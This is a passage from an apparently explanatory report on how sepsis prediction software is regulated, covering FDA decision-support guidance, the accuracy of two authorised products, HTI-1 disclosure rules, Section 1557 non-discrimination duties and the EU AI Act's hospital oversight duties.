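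The more important change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules on software that gives a single answer, if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A vendor might argue that this exempts a sepsis score without an alert. In a March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials said that a single risk score can qualify and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. But the clinician would still need enough time to review the basis for the score, and it is doubtful they would have it when a patient may be hours from septic shock.

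For sepsis alerts, the revision changed the FDA's reasoning more than the result. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, also concludes that the revision was not a fundamental move towards deregulation. The FDA's website still listed the January guidance as final in September 2026.

### The authorised products

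In late May 2026, the database page *FDA Product Code SAK* listed only two products in the FDA's class for sepsis prediction software, one from Prenosis and one from Bayesian Health. Epic's models were not in the class. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, so a vendor can dispute whether its software is a device. A hospital should ask any vendor whether its sepsis score has FDA authorisation and, if not, why the vendor believes the score does not need it.

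The FDA created this device class when it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses up to 22 measurements to place a patient in one of four risk groups. The authorisation letter limits the product to adults for whom a clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture, so it cannot be used to find patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis (FDA, 2024).

Bayesian Health's product monitors all adults in emergency departments and hospitals throughout their stay. Medical Device Network reports that it is part of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, and attributes its FDA clearance to the study that linked prompt responses to fewer deaths. However, the FDA's clearance summary (2026) describes a different study, which tested accuracy in 7,732 visits to four hospitals.

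The software flagged 185 of the 233 visits with sepsis (79.4%) and left 89.5% of the visits without sepsis unflagged. The company's preset goal was for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% for both figures. The first figure missed this goal, with a lower end of 74.2%, but the FDA judged the overall performance equivalent to that of the ImmunoScore and cleared the device on 30 April 2026.

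Only 221 of the 1,895 flags were correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 11.7%. The PPV was about 19% when counted by visit, because some patients had several flags. A flag counted as correct if it appeared within 24 hours before or after sepsis began, so the study did not show how often the software gave an early warning. Hospitals therefore still need to test FDA-cleared software locally, and staff may still see many false alarms.

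The study dealt with part of the labelling problem. Software first set aside visits with no sign of infection and organ dysfunction. Physicians then judged the rest and also checked some of the visits the software had set aside.

Manufacturers in this class must monitor accuracy after launch, look for the causes of any change and tell users how the product is performing. A hospital with an authorised product should ask for those reports and compare them with its own results. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for Bayesian Health's device shows no approved plan for future changes. Such a plan would have let the company make specified updates without a new application, so without one, major changes to the algorithm may need another FDA review.

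In November 2025, the FDA also cleared a version of IntelliSep, a laboratory test that assesses sepsis risk. The test is in a separate class from alert software.

If a medical device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must also tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer. Staff who investigate harm after a sepsis alert should therefore know whether the software counts as a device.

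### Transparency and non-discrimination

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers certified health-record software, including Epic's. Since January 2025, developers that supply a predictive model with such software have had to give users access to 31 items of information about the model. These include its purpose, its inputs, the data used to develop it, and any tests of its accuracy and fairness. The developer may state that some information, such as the results of an outside test, is unavailable, so a hospital should check for such gaps. The rule applies to the developer and does not require the hospital to test the model.

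In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements. A hospital can protect itself by requiring the same disclosures, and advance notice of every update, in its contract.

Non-discrimination duties fall on the hospital itself. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a 2024 regulation has required those programmes to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. Epic's version 2 uses age, so a hospital that runs it should include it.

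The regulation does not forbid using age, which is medically relevant to sepsis. But a hospital should know whether its threshold misses more cases in one group than in another, as happened with younger adults in Tuttle and colleagues' study. It should also look beyond the model's listed inputs. A nurse may, for instance, find it harder to recognise new confusion in a patient who has dementia or speaks another language, and the software then receives poorer information. Comparing missed cases, false alarms and response times by group each year would help the hospital find such differences and document its efforts.

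### The European Union

In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally a medical device, and an independent body usually has to assess it before sale. The stricter classes, which could include sepsis alerts, cover software whose errors could cause serious harm or death.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that need this independent assessment. Hospitals that use such a system must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers patients. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. The US rules on devices, health records and discrimination impose no equivalent general duty on hospitals to monitor a sepsis score and suspend it when it becomes unsafe.
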